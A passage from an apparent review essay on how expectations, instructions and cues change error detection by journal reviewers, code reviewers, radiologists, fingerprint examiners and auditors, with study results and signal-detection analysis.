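According to Discover, the main analysis left out about half of the participants because they said afterwards that they had noticed the trick. They tended to have done well on the logic problems, so the rejections came from a group that probably reasoned less well, or paid less attention, than the full sample. The switch also made the argument appear to contradict the participant's own answer, so people may have been stricter both because the argument seemed to be someone else's and because it disagreed with them. Reviewers who expect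 to agree with a stranger might not become stricter at all.

### Considering the opposite

People usually find more faults in a study that contradicts their views. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston compared two instructions meant to reduce this bias. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment evaluated studies of whether it deters murder. The experimenters asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have evaluated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

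Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the plea for fairness did. The same was true in a second experiment, in which people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. The plea may have failed because people who evaluate evidence unfairly usually believe they are being fair. Asking them to imagine the opposite result gives them a specific task, and it can lead them to an objection they would not otherwise have raised against a study they liked.

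Neither experiment measured whether people found more real errors. The instruction could have made participants equally strict with both sides or equally lenient with both, and either would count as less bias. The instruction is best suited to evaluators who already know how to find flaws but apply that skill unevenly.

### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Journal reviewers expect to find faults and are trained to do so, but a study's results can still affect how closely they examine it. Emerson and colleagues tested this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010). They sent one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial report to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. The versions contained the same planted errors and differed only in whether they reported a difference between the treatments.

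| Measure | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found, average per reviewer | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found about twice as many errors when the trial had no positive result, although they weren't told to be more critical. Selective scrutiny could explain this: reviewers may have examined the methods closely only when the result disappointed them. But these figures don't include objections to sound parts of the paper, so it is unclear whether reviewers became more perceptive or merely more critical. Either change could also explain why they gave an identical methods section a lower score, since reviewers who had noticed more errors had good reason to mark it down. Some flaws may also seem more relevant when a trial finds nothing, because they could have caused it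 to miss a real effect.

Even the more critical reviewers found less than one planted error each on average. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect* (2008), Schroter and colleagues tested whether training improves error detection among 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers received up to three test papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor planted errors.

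Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a small effect. These averages include only planted errors, so again they don't measure how often reviewers objected to something that wasn't an error.

Reviewers may not report every error they see, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. The averages would then understate what they noticed, but this can't explain the reviews that did not recommend rejection. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. An editor therefore can't assume from a favourable review that the reviewer checked how patients were assigned and found nothing wrong.

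## Experiments on code review

Programmers usually have colleagues read their changes before adding them to a shared program, a process called code review. The reviewer sees the old and new code side by side, comments on particular lines, and either approves the change or asks for revisions. As in journal review, the reviewer seldom knows whether anything is wrong or what kind of error to expect.

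Companies use code review to find faults, keep code readable and spread knowledge of it within a team. Most of the problems fixed through review concern maintainability, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). A vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, may leave the code readable and make no difference to honest users, so a reviewer can check style and function carefully without thinking about security. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, a large open-source browser project, concern possible security flaws. That figure is low partly because few changes contain such flaws, so measuring how many vulnerabilities reviewers miss requires an experiment with planted ones.

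### Asking reviewers to think about security

In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of Java code that let users register for a website. The code had two planted vulnerabilities. When the program failed to save a new account, it wrote the user's private details to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

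The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same information and a checklist, with 22 questions for one group and only the seven relevant to this code for the other. Nobody learned in advance that the code contained a vulnerability.

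| Condition | Reviewers | Found the leak into the log | Found the outdated password method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Asked, with 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Asked, with 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper's abstract describes an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is an odds ratio. Eight of the 33 reviewers without security instructions (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the 117 in the other groups (72%). The odds of finding one rose about eightfold, from 0.32 to 2.5, while the probability tripled, which is still a very large effect for such a simple request.

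Braz and colleagues did not report false alarms, and every reviewer saw flawed code, so sensitivity (d') can't be calculated from their results. A lower criterion could explain the whole increase, but if reviewers had wrongly reported a vulnerability in 5% of sound changes before, they would then have to report one in about 36%. A comment also counted as a hit only if it identified the planted flaw, so a vague suspicion would not have been enough.

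In the group without security instructions, the reason reviewers gave most often for missing the leak was that they had focused on other aspects of the code. One reviewer said they had been thinking about structure and readability, but that they would probably have missed the leak anyway. Another reviewer, who had missed the outdated password method, had assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment.

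Longer review time probably doesn't explain the whole benefit either. People who spent more time on the review were more likely to find the leak, but the instruction still had a large effect after the researchers adjusted for review time. The instruction seems to have changed what people looked for as well as how long they looked, much as proofreaders in the previous section read differently when looking for wrong words instead of non-words.

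The experiment can't show whether this focus on security made reviewers more likely to miss other kinds of bugs, because the researchers had tried to remove all such bugs from the code. Most people who opened the experiment also didn't finish it, and those who did may have been more motivated than a typical reviewer at work.

Programmers can also overlook security when they write code. Braz and colleagues describe research in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution achieved at least some security.

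### Checklists and step-by-step strategies

The checklists in *Less is More* produced no clear gain over just asking reviewers to look for security issues. Reviewers with the seven-question list found the outdated password method slightly more often than those who were only asked. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 28 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Detection rates for the leak into the log were almost identical.

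Reviewers' lack of knowledge seems to have limited how much a checklist could help. A question about password protection can direct a reviewer to the relevant line, but a reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe, as one participant did, still won't recognize the flaw. In the experiments on the Moses illusion, by contrast, questions that reminded people of a distinguishing fact improved their sensitivity. A checklist might work better if it named the unsafe methods, though it would then help only with flaws that its author had anticipated.

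Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. Some said it had made them recheck a line. The checklist may have helped them, or they may have credited it with something they would have found after the security instruction alone.

Every group with a checklist also received that instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well a checklist works by itself. Earlier results on checklists are mixed. Braz and colleagues describe a study in which a checklist helped undergraduates find more faults with half as many false positives, which would mean they got better at telling flawed code from sound code. Braz and colleagues also cite several comparisons that found no significant difference between checklists and unstructured reading, including two that used software requirements instead of code.

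Task difficulty may help explain these differences. The Swiss research magazine Horizons describes an experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves in which 70 participants had no aid, a simple checklist, or a guided checklist that took them step by step through what to check, where and when. Inexperienced reviewers found more errors in simple code with the guided checklist. The simple checklist gave better results in complex code, which Wurzel Gonçalves attributes to reviewers' freedom to choose their own route. These results are tentative because most participants were new to code review and performed poorly in every condition.

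Experienced reviewers might find a fixed route even more restrictive. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed and interviewed reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good, and found that they used opportunistic strategies, adapting their approach to the code as they went. This is a reason not to assume that a procedure designed for beginners will suit experts, though it doesn't show that guided checklists would make experts worse.

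### A warning after the first review

The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues tested a different kind of prompt. Its 146 participants reviewed code for managing employees' holidays without knowing that the study was about security. Eighty of them saw a version open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. The other 66 saw a version that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

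After the review, participants learned that the study was about security and answered questions on the subject. The experimenters then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited them to look again unless they thought they had already found it.

| Vulnerability | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
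| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 45 |

Some of the 20 people who succeeded on the second attempt might have done so without a warning, just by reading the code again. The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning. But most of those who found the SQL injection late said they had needed a reminder to focus on security.

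A few said instead that they had noticed the problem the first time but weren't confident that it was a vulnerability. For them, the warning only lowered the amount of evidence they wanted before objecting. Their first reviews would count as misses even though they had seen the flaw.

The code also contained an ordinary bug in the handling of an unusual case. In eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked quantity, the reviewer had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Someone who knows there is a flaw and has found a plausible candidate has little reason to keep looking. The students in *Great expectations* who stopped after one target behaved similarly. Overall, however, people who found the ordinary bug were not significantly less likely to find the vulnerability.

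Even after the security warning, none of the seventy people who had missed the ordinary bug in the first review reported it in the second. They may not have reread the code for general faults, or may have noticed the bug and left it out because the question was about security. Either way, a team shouldn't assume that a security warning will make reviewers more careful about other kinds of faults.

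The two experiments by Braz and colleagues used different code and gave their prompts at different times, but we can compare the share of misses that each prompt seems to have prevented. If the 2022 instruction to look for security issues didn't cause anyone to overlook a flaw, it prevented about 45% of misses for the leak and 50% for the outdated password method. The 2021 warning recovered 46% of misses for SQL injection, but only 13% for the unchecked quantity.

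The similarity of the first three figures may be a coincidence, but the much lower figure for the unchecked quantity makes sense. That flaw has no famous attack associated with it, so a reviewer has to imagine someone asking for a negative amount and work out what would happen. Telling people to think about security can prompt them to use knowledge they already have, but they may need training or a concrete example to recognise an unfamiliar flaw.

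### What an earlier comment brings to mind

Reviewers can also get such an example from each other, because most review tools show them their colleagues' earlier comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment about one bug helps people find another of the same kind, and whether it distracts them from other kinds.

The 85 developers in this experiment each reviewed one of two pieces of code. Each piece contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Some developers saw a comment from a supposed earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind, and the others saw no comment. The experimenters asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible as quickly as possible and to ignore style.

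In one piece of code, the comment was about a null value, an empty value that can crash a program expecting something else. Reviewers seldom check for null values passed into a function because they assume the rest of the program has already checked. In the other piece of code, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that made the program return the wrong result. Reviewers normally look for such bugs.

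| Comment shown | Bug to find | Found with comment | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Another null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The only significant effect was for the second null-value bug. Spadini and colleagues report an odds ratio of about 12, though the probability of finding the bug was only about five times as high. Because the sample was so small, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 68. The researchers conclude that a comment reminds reviewers of a kind of bug they would otherwise overlook, but adds little when they are already looking for it.

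A comment can also tell reviewers what their team regards as a fault. A reviewer may notice that a value could be null but not report it because they consider it another programmer's responsibility. If a colleague then objects to the same thing elsewhere, the reviewer might start reporting it without having become better at noticing it. The study does not report how often reviewers flagged harmless null values, so it can't separate this change in criterion from better detection.

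It also provides only weak evidence that comments don't distract reviewers. In both pieces of code, reviewers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug slightly less often. The larger difference was 67% compared with 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 43 percentage points to a gain of 11. Some reviewers who saw the corner-case comment also said they had concentrated on such cases and ignored null values.

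Reviewers did not reliably judge how much a comment had influenced them. Half of those who found the second corner-case bug after seeing a comment said the comment had influenced them extremely, but the rate at which people found that bug did not differ significantly between those who saw a comment and those who didn't.

### Labels that attribute code to an AI

Reviewers may also review code differently depending on who they think wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues studied this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before AI coding assistants became common, but the experimenters labelled parts of two files as written by a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage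 without it, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

Participants looked at the labelled code for longer. The extra time was negligible for very short or simple passages, but was about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line passage. The label did not clearly change how far their eyes jumped between points in the code. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

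That conclusion depends on a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice in the same way will spend twice as long on it without making shorter jumps, and might find the fault only on the second reading. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score how many of them participants found, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore shows that the label attracted attention, but not whether that attention helped people find errors or led them to object to sound code.

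The label also highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants said they used this prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched, while others read the prompt first to understand what the code was for. Part of the extra time could therefore come from having a description to compare with the code, rather than from suspicion of AI. An experiment could test this by attaching the same description to passages with a human author's name.

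Most participants (20 of 32) said they judged all the code by the same standards. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect few logic errors and looked for poor style or inconsistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on whether the code did the right thing. Two reviewers who see the same label can therefore look for different faults, depending on their experience with AI.

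Reviewers' beliefs about who wrote the code can also change how they interpret something odd in it. A game developer in the study said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, but that the same complexity from an AI would immediately seem suspicious. This difference could help reviewers if AI tools add needless complexity more often than people do. If they don't, it would lead reviewers to question good code by an AI and excuse bad code by a colleague.

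Earlier experiments used labels for automatic repair tools, which generate fixes for known bugs. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, found that people reviewed patches differently depending on whether they were labeled as written by a human or a machine. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers of supposedly automated patches looked less at the code and more at the tests, and the length of their eye movements again did not differ significantly. Checking the tests can be a sensible way to verify a patch, but the tests are weaker evidence if the tool generated the patch to pass them.

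How much reviewers appear to trust these tools also depends on what researchers ask. Participants in Bertram and colleagues' experiment preferred the readability and style of patches they thought a person had written, yet were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool. Reviewers who dislike a machine's style don't necessarily expect its code to fail.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, used eye-tracking and brain imaging to study how 37 students reviewed code labeled as written by women, men or machines. They found a bias against patches labeled as machine-written. As with the other labels, a bias in how people review or accept code doesn't show whether the label makes them better at finding faults.

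*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy, though it varied the supposed author's experience instead of whether the author was human. Thirty-seven students each reviewed six patches that appeared to come from either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a less experienced one paid $40. The label affected how students distributed their attention over the code, but made no significant difference to their performance. With so few patches per student, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that eye movements can change without a change in error detection.

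Yabesi and colleagues also labelled each patch as high or low priority. Priority affected how long students took, and they rated high-priority patches as better even though the researchers had controlled for quality. It did not affect whether they accepted a patch, and the students did not report that either label had influenced them. Asking reviewers is therefore probably not enough to find out whether a label has changed their judgement.

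## Tests, field studies and case reports from professional examiners

Volunteers in a laboratory form their expectations in an hour or two, while a radiologist who reads screening X-rays has formed them over years. The radiologist also has skills that the volunteers lack and knows that a mistake can harm someone. Any of these differences could make a researcher's instruction matter less. But experience could matter more, because a professional may look at hundreds of images without finding what they are looking for.

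### Radiologists told how many films are abnormal

Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Half of the films showed a lesion in the lungs. The researchers told one group to expect 9 abnormal films in one reading and 15 in the other. They told a second group to expect 15 and 22, and gave a third group the number 15 for one reading and no number for the other. Radiologists spent longer on each film and looked at more places when they expected more abnormal films, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

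The study measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a radiologist finds a random abnormal film more suspicious than a random normal one. This area would not change if the radiologist became equally more suspicious of every film. The result therefore provides evidence about sensitivity (d') but little about the criterion.

*Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?* (2014), a follow-up with the same design, reports hits and false alarms separately. The d' and c values below come from its group averages, and the times are medians for the 16 radiologists with eye-tracking results.

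| Group and number told | Time on a normal film | Abnormal films caught | Normal films called abnormal | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, told 9 | 8.5 s | 87% | 18% | 2.04 | −0.11 |
| A, told 15 | 11.8 s | 92% | 27% | 2.02 | −0.40 |
| B, told 15 | 17.0 s | 93% | 47% | 1.55 | −0.70 |
| B, told 22 | 18.3 s | 93% | 55% | 1.35 | −0.80 |
| C, told 15 | 14.5 s | 94% | 36% | 1.91 | −0.60 |
| C, told nothing | 18.6 s | 95% | 41% | 1.87 | −0.71 |

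In groups A and B, false alarms rose and c fell when the number was higher, as signal detection theory predicts. But c fell by only 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B, when it should have fallen by about 0.4 and 0.7 if both kinds of error are equally bad. Most of the change in group A came from one radiologist, who wrongly flagged one normal film when told 9 and eight when told 15. The other six wrongly flagged a total of 18 films in one reading and 20 in the other.

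The radiologists didn't treat the number they were given as a quota. Those told that 9 films were abnormal called about 16 abnormal, close to the true number. They may have stopped believing that figure of 9 once they found a tenth lesion.

The effect on time is more convincing, though it is easy to exaggerate. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which reanalyses both experiments, gives averages of 8–10 seconds per normal film at the lowest stated number and 17–18 seconds at the highest. But different people read the films at those two extremes, and group B was slower than group A even when both heard the same number. With a higher number, the same people took about 3 seconds longer in group A and 1 second longer in group B.

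Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, found even less effect of expectations. They showed 13 trainee radiologists ten 30-second videos of travel through a patient's colon, half of which contained a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous). The trainees saw the same ten videos three times, but believed the videos came from populations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of people had an abnormality. In that order, the trainees found 71%, 86% and 75% of the polyps, and clicked on something harmless in 28%, 40% and 40% of the polyp-free videos. Two difficult polyps accounted for most of the differences in detection. At every stated level, the trainees took about half a second to look at a polyp once it appeared.

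This experiment could not have detected a longer search, because the trainees couldn't pause or rewind the videos. The instruction was also weak. Ten videos from a population where 20% of people have polyps could easily include three or four polyps, so a trainee who kept finding them had no reason to think the researchers were wrong.

An expectation may have more influence when it comes from a patient's history. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays, ten of which contained a nodule. They read the set twice, with different patient information each time. They called more normal films abnormal when they thought the patients had previously had cancer than when they thought the patients were visa applicants having a routine check. The share of nodules they caught did not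 change significantly. *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists* (Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 17 radiologists, in which histories that suggested disease also led to longer searches.

These experiments show that experts search longer when they expect more disease, but there is little sign that the extra time helps them tell diseased from healthy patients. The experiments don't cover screening conditions, because the lowest stated share of diseased patients was 20%, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that 0.3–0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer.

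Expertise also seems to change how people respond when the actual share of positive cases varies. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields became more willing. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists look for three kinds of lesion that differed in frequency. The radiologists missed the most common kind more often than the others, the opposite of the usual low-prevalence effect. Differences in how serious or how visible the lesions were might explain this.

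### Known cancers in ordinary screening work

A clinic usually can't tell that a radiologist has missed a cancer until the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, which can be years later. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this problem by secretly adding 100 old mammograms with known outcomes to the regular work of a hospital in Boston. Half showed a cancer, and half came from women who had remained healthy for at least two years.

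The researchers gave the cases fictitious names. They also spread them over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases called abnormal | d' | c |
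|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. Those cancers were therefore visible to a specialist who looked for them. The rise in false alarms was not statistically significant.

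The d' and c values calculated from these averages suggest that radiologists were both more willing to report a cancer in the test and better at recognising one. The gain in d' is uncertain because each mammogram had only one reader in the clinic, often one who did not take the test. If the gain is real, a longer or less interrupted search could explain it. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that varying the true share of abnormal chest X-rays did not change the area under the ROC curve. Evans and colleagues note that a later analysis of those data found changes in confidence consistent with a criterion shift.

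Their experiment can't show how much of the difference came from expectation, because the room, the pace and the consequences also changed. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real, so motivation would have narrowed the difference. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out fatigue or distraction. A cleaner comparison would be impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

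Even in the clinic, these radiologists reported cancer far more readily than its rarity alone would justify. Under the formula for the best threshold, they behaved as if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. A low-prevalence effect can therefore coexist with a strong and deliberate bias towards caution.

Hospitals more often study missed cancers by reviewing old images. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, Norwegian reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer was later found. They judged that 22% had shown an obvious sign and another 32% a minor or non-specific one. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* found that the original radiologists had missed 64% of breast cancers visible on chest scans. Three radiologists who reread the scans, knowing that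 the patients were later diagnosed with breast cancer, were 81% to 90% accurate.

The reviewers in both studies knew what disease to look for, unlike the original radiologists. Neither comparison shows how many healthy women the same reviewers would have flagged if they had held the same belief about them. Such reviews help show what a missed cancer looks like, but they exaggerate how easy it was to see without that knowledge.

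### What a narrow cue costs

A cue that tells evaluators where to look can make them less likely to notice something elsewhere. Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a medical image, is a good test because researchers can control where the mark appears. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues edited masses into real mammograms. Each group of participants had 24 volunteers, mostly in their twenties, who were not radiologists and had just learned what the masses looked like.

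When a mammogram contained a mass, a red box surrounded it 60% of the time, appeared somewhere else 20% of the time and was absent the other 20%. The volunteers knew that the box could be wrong. The table shows the share of cancers they missed when 2% of mammograms contained a cancer. The last column comes from separate groups who never saw a box.

| Task | Cancer inside the box | Cancer outside the box | No box on this image | Never any boxes |
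|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one familiar cancer | 6% | 15% | 26% | 10% |
| Find any of eight masses | 3% | 24% | 16% | 20% |

In the harder task, people missed eight times as many cancers outside the box as inside it. When they did detect a cancer outside the box, they correctly identified it 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest people assumed that any mass the computer had not marked was probably benign.

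In the easier task, people missed 26% of cancers when the box was absent, presumably because they took its absence to mean that the image was clear. The group that never had help missed far fewer. Averaged over all three situations, people with the computer's help missed about 11.5% of cancers, and those without it missed 10.2%.

In the harder task, the aid cut the overall miss rate from 20% to 10%. But false alarms rose from 13% to about 36%, so much of the benefit may have come from a lower criterion. These comparisons between groups are approximate, but they show how an average can hide the harm a wrong cue does.

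Kunar and colleagues expect that training might protect radiologists from this effect, but they cite a small 2004 study in which radiologists were also more likely to miss masses in unmarked areas. Experience did help in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks. In cases where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

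A narrow task can also make examiners miss things, even without any mark on the image. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. Most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. A gorilla has no medical meaning, so the experiment probably overstates how often radiologists miss an unexpected disease. But it shows that expertise in finding one thing doesn't guarantee noticing another.

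### Fingerprint examiners and their own past decisions

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decide whether the same finger made both. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether a misleading story would change that decision. They found five examiners, averaging 17 years' experience, who had each declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches.

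The five examiners had agreed to be tested sometime within a year but didn't know when. A colleague then gave each of them the pair of prints from their own old case and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing investigation. They could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again called the prints a match, three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

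The experiment had no condition in which the examiners saw their old prints again without the story, so some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners changed their conclusions about 10% of the time when they saw the same prints again. If that rate applied here, at least four of the five examiners would change their conclusions by chance in only about one in 2,000 such experiments. The story almost certainly had an effect, but five people are too few to establish how common it is. The 95% confidence interval for the share of examiners who would change their conclusions runs from 28% to more than 99%.

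The story was also unusually strong, because it included the supposed right answer. Dror and Charlton later gave six examiners eight pairs each, some with more ordinary hints, such as that a suspect had confessed. When given a misleading hint, examiners departed from their earlier decision about one time in six, not far above the 10% baseline.

It might be reasonable for an examiner to doubt a match after hearing that the FBI has withdrawn it. But a court or a detective treats the examiner's conclusion as separate evidence. If the examiner has already taken the reported withdrawal into account, anyone who combines that report with the examiner's conclusion counts it twice.

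Dror and colleagues used only true matches and pushed every examiner towards "no match", so their results can't show whether a story makes examiners worse at telling matches from non-matches or only changes how much similarity they require. In the team's earlier work with students, an emotional context affected judgements of ambiguous prints but had little effect on clear ones, which fits the idea that people rely more on context when the evidence is weak.

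### The Mayfield case

The real Madrid case pushed examiners in the other direction, towards a false match. After the bombing of commuter trains on 11 March 2004, Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI ran it through a computer database and on 19 March identified it as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general examined the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

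On 13 April, the Spanish police laboratory reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. The FBI laboratory reaffirmed its conclusion two days later, before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI, but on the same day the Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

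The investigators attributed the original error to more than expectation. Ten details in the crime-scene print had a similar arrangement in both men's fingerprints, which is extremely unusual. Searching the database made such a coincidence more likely, because the search picks the closest candidates from a huge number of prints. When the true source's prints are missing from the database, as Daoud's were, the closest candidate can be a wrong but very convincing match.

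After finding these similarities, the examiners began to see further details in the blurred crime-scene print that were really only in Mayfield's, apparently because they expected to. The investigators call this reasoning backwards, or circular reasoning. The examiners also explained away an entire section that did not match by supposing that a different finger had touched the bag, although the pressure and ridge flow suggested a single touch. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but together they required too many coincidences.

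This evidence shows better than a laboratory experiment how a wrong belief can survive several checks in real work. It can't give an error rate, because the investigation examined one case already known to be an error. The investigation also didn't compare that case with similar ones in which the examiners were right, or compare the examiners with others who had never seen Mayfield's print. The error was discovered only because another country's police were working on the same fingerprint, so ordinary records may understate how often such mistakes occur.

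### Blind verification and its limits

An FBI examiner who checked the Mayfield identification knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Some members of an international panel that reviewed the case thought this knowledge had tainted the check. The obvious remedy is blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion.

Blinding makes the second opinion more informative because the second examiner can't simply defer to the first. But it doesn't help if both examiners make the same mistake for the same reason. A blind examiner would still have seen ten unusually similar details in the Madrid prints. The inspector general listed the lack of independent verification among the possible causes of the error but could not say definitively that it had contributed.

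An examiner who isn't told the first conclusion may still guess it. If a laboratory sends only declared matches for verification, everyone who receives a pair knows what the previous examiner decided. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to mix in pairs that did not match, which takes more staff time and is difficult for a small office.

Knowing a colleague's conclusion doesn't always cause errors, either. In 2009, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim told some fingerprint experts what a colleague had supposedly concluded and gave others no such information. The experts who were told reached fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors, perhaps because they became more cautious, but novices tended to follow wrong suggestions. An examiner who says "inconclusive" more often will also fail to identify some guilty people.

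Hiding the first examiner's conclusion also wouldn't prevent circular reasoning, because the second examiner still has to look at the suspect's print. A more direct remedy is to have examiners record the details of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. Several panel members thought the first examiner had not fully analysed the crime-scene print before searching the database, and the panel recommended fuller documentation. A written record would show which details an examiner noticed only after seeing the suspect's print, although the examiner could still change their mind.

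### Auditors and the presumption of honesty

Auditors get much of their evidence from the managers responsible for the accounts they are checking. Under US auditing standards, auditors should assume neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. Researchers call this attitude neutrality and contrast it with presumptive doubt, in which an auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise.

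In 2014, Quadackers, Groot and Wright compared the two attitudes among 96 auditors from a large firm in the Netherlands. A questionnaire about distrust predicted the auditors' scepticism about a client better than one designed to measure neutral scepticism, especially when the client seemed risky. But the researchers measured attitudes the auditors already had, so the result can't show that an instruction to presume dishonesty would have the same effect.

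Carpenter and Reimers came closer to testing an instruction in 2013, when they varied how strongly an audit partner emphasised scepticism and how many signs of fraud a case contained. The emphasis helped audit managers pick out the relevant risk factors. However, telling auditors to be sceptical is a milder instruction than telling them to presume dishonesty, and spotting a risk factor is only the first step in establishing fraud.

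Greater scepticism may be worthwhile even if it only lowers auditors' criterion, because an auditor who has doubts can ask for invoices or bank records. However, it also creates extra work for every honest client.

### Test images in baggage screening

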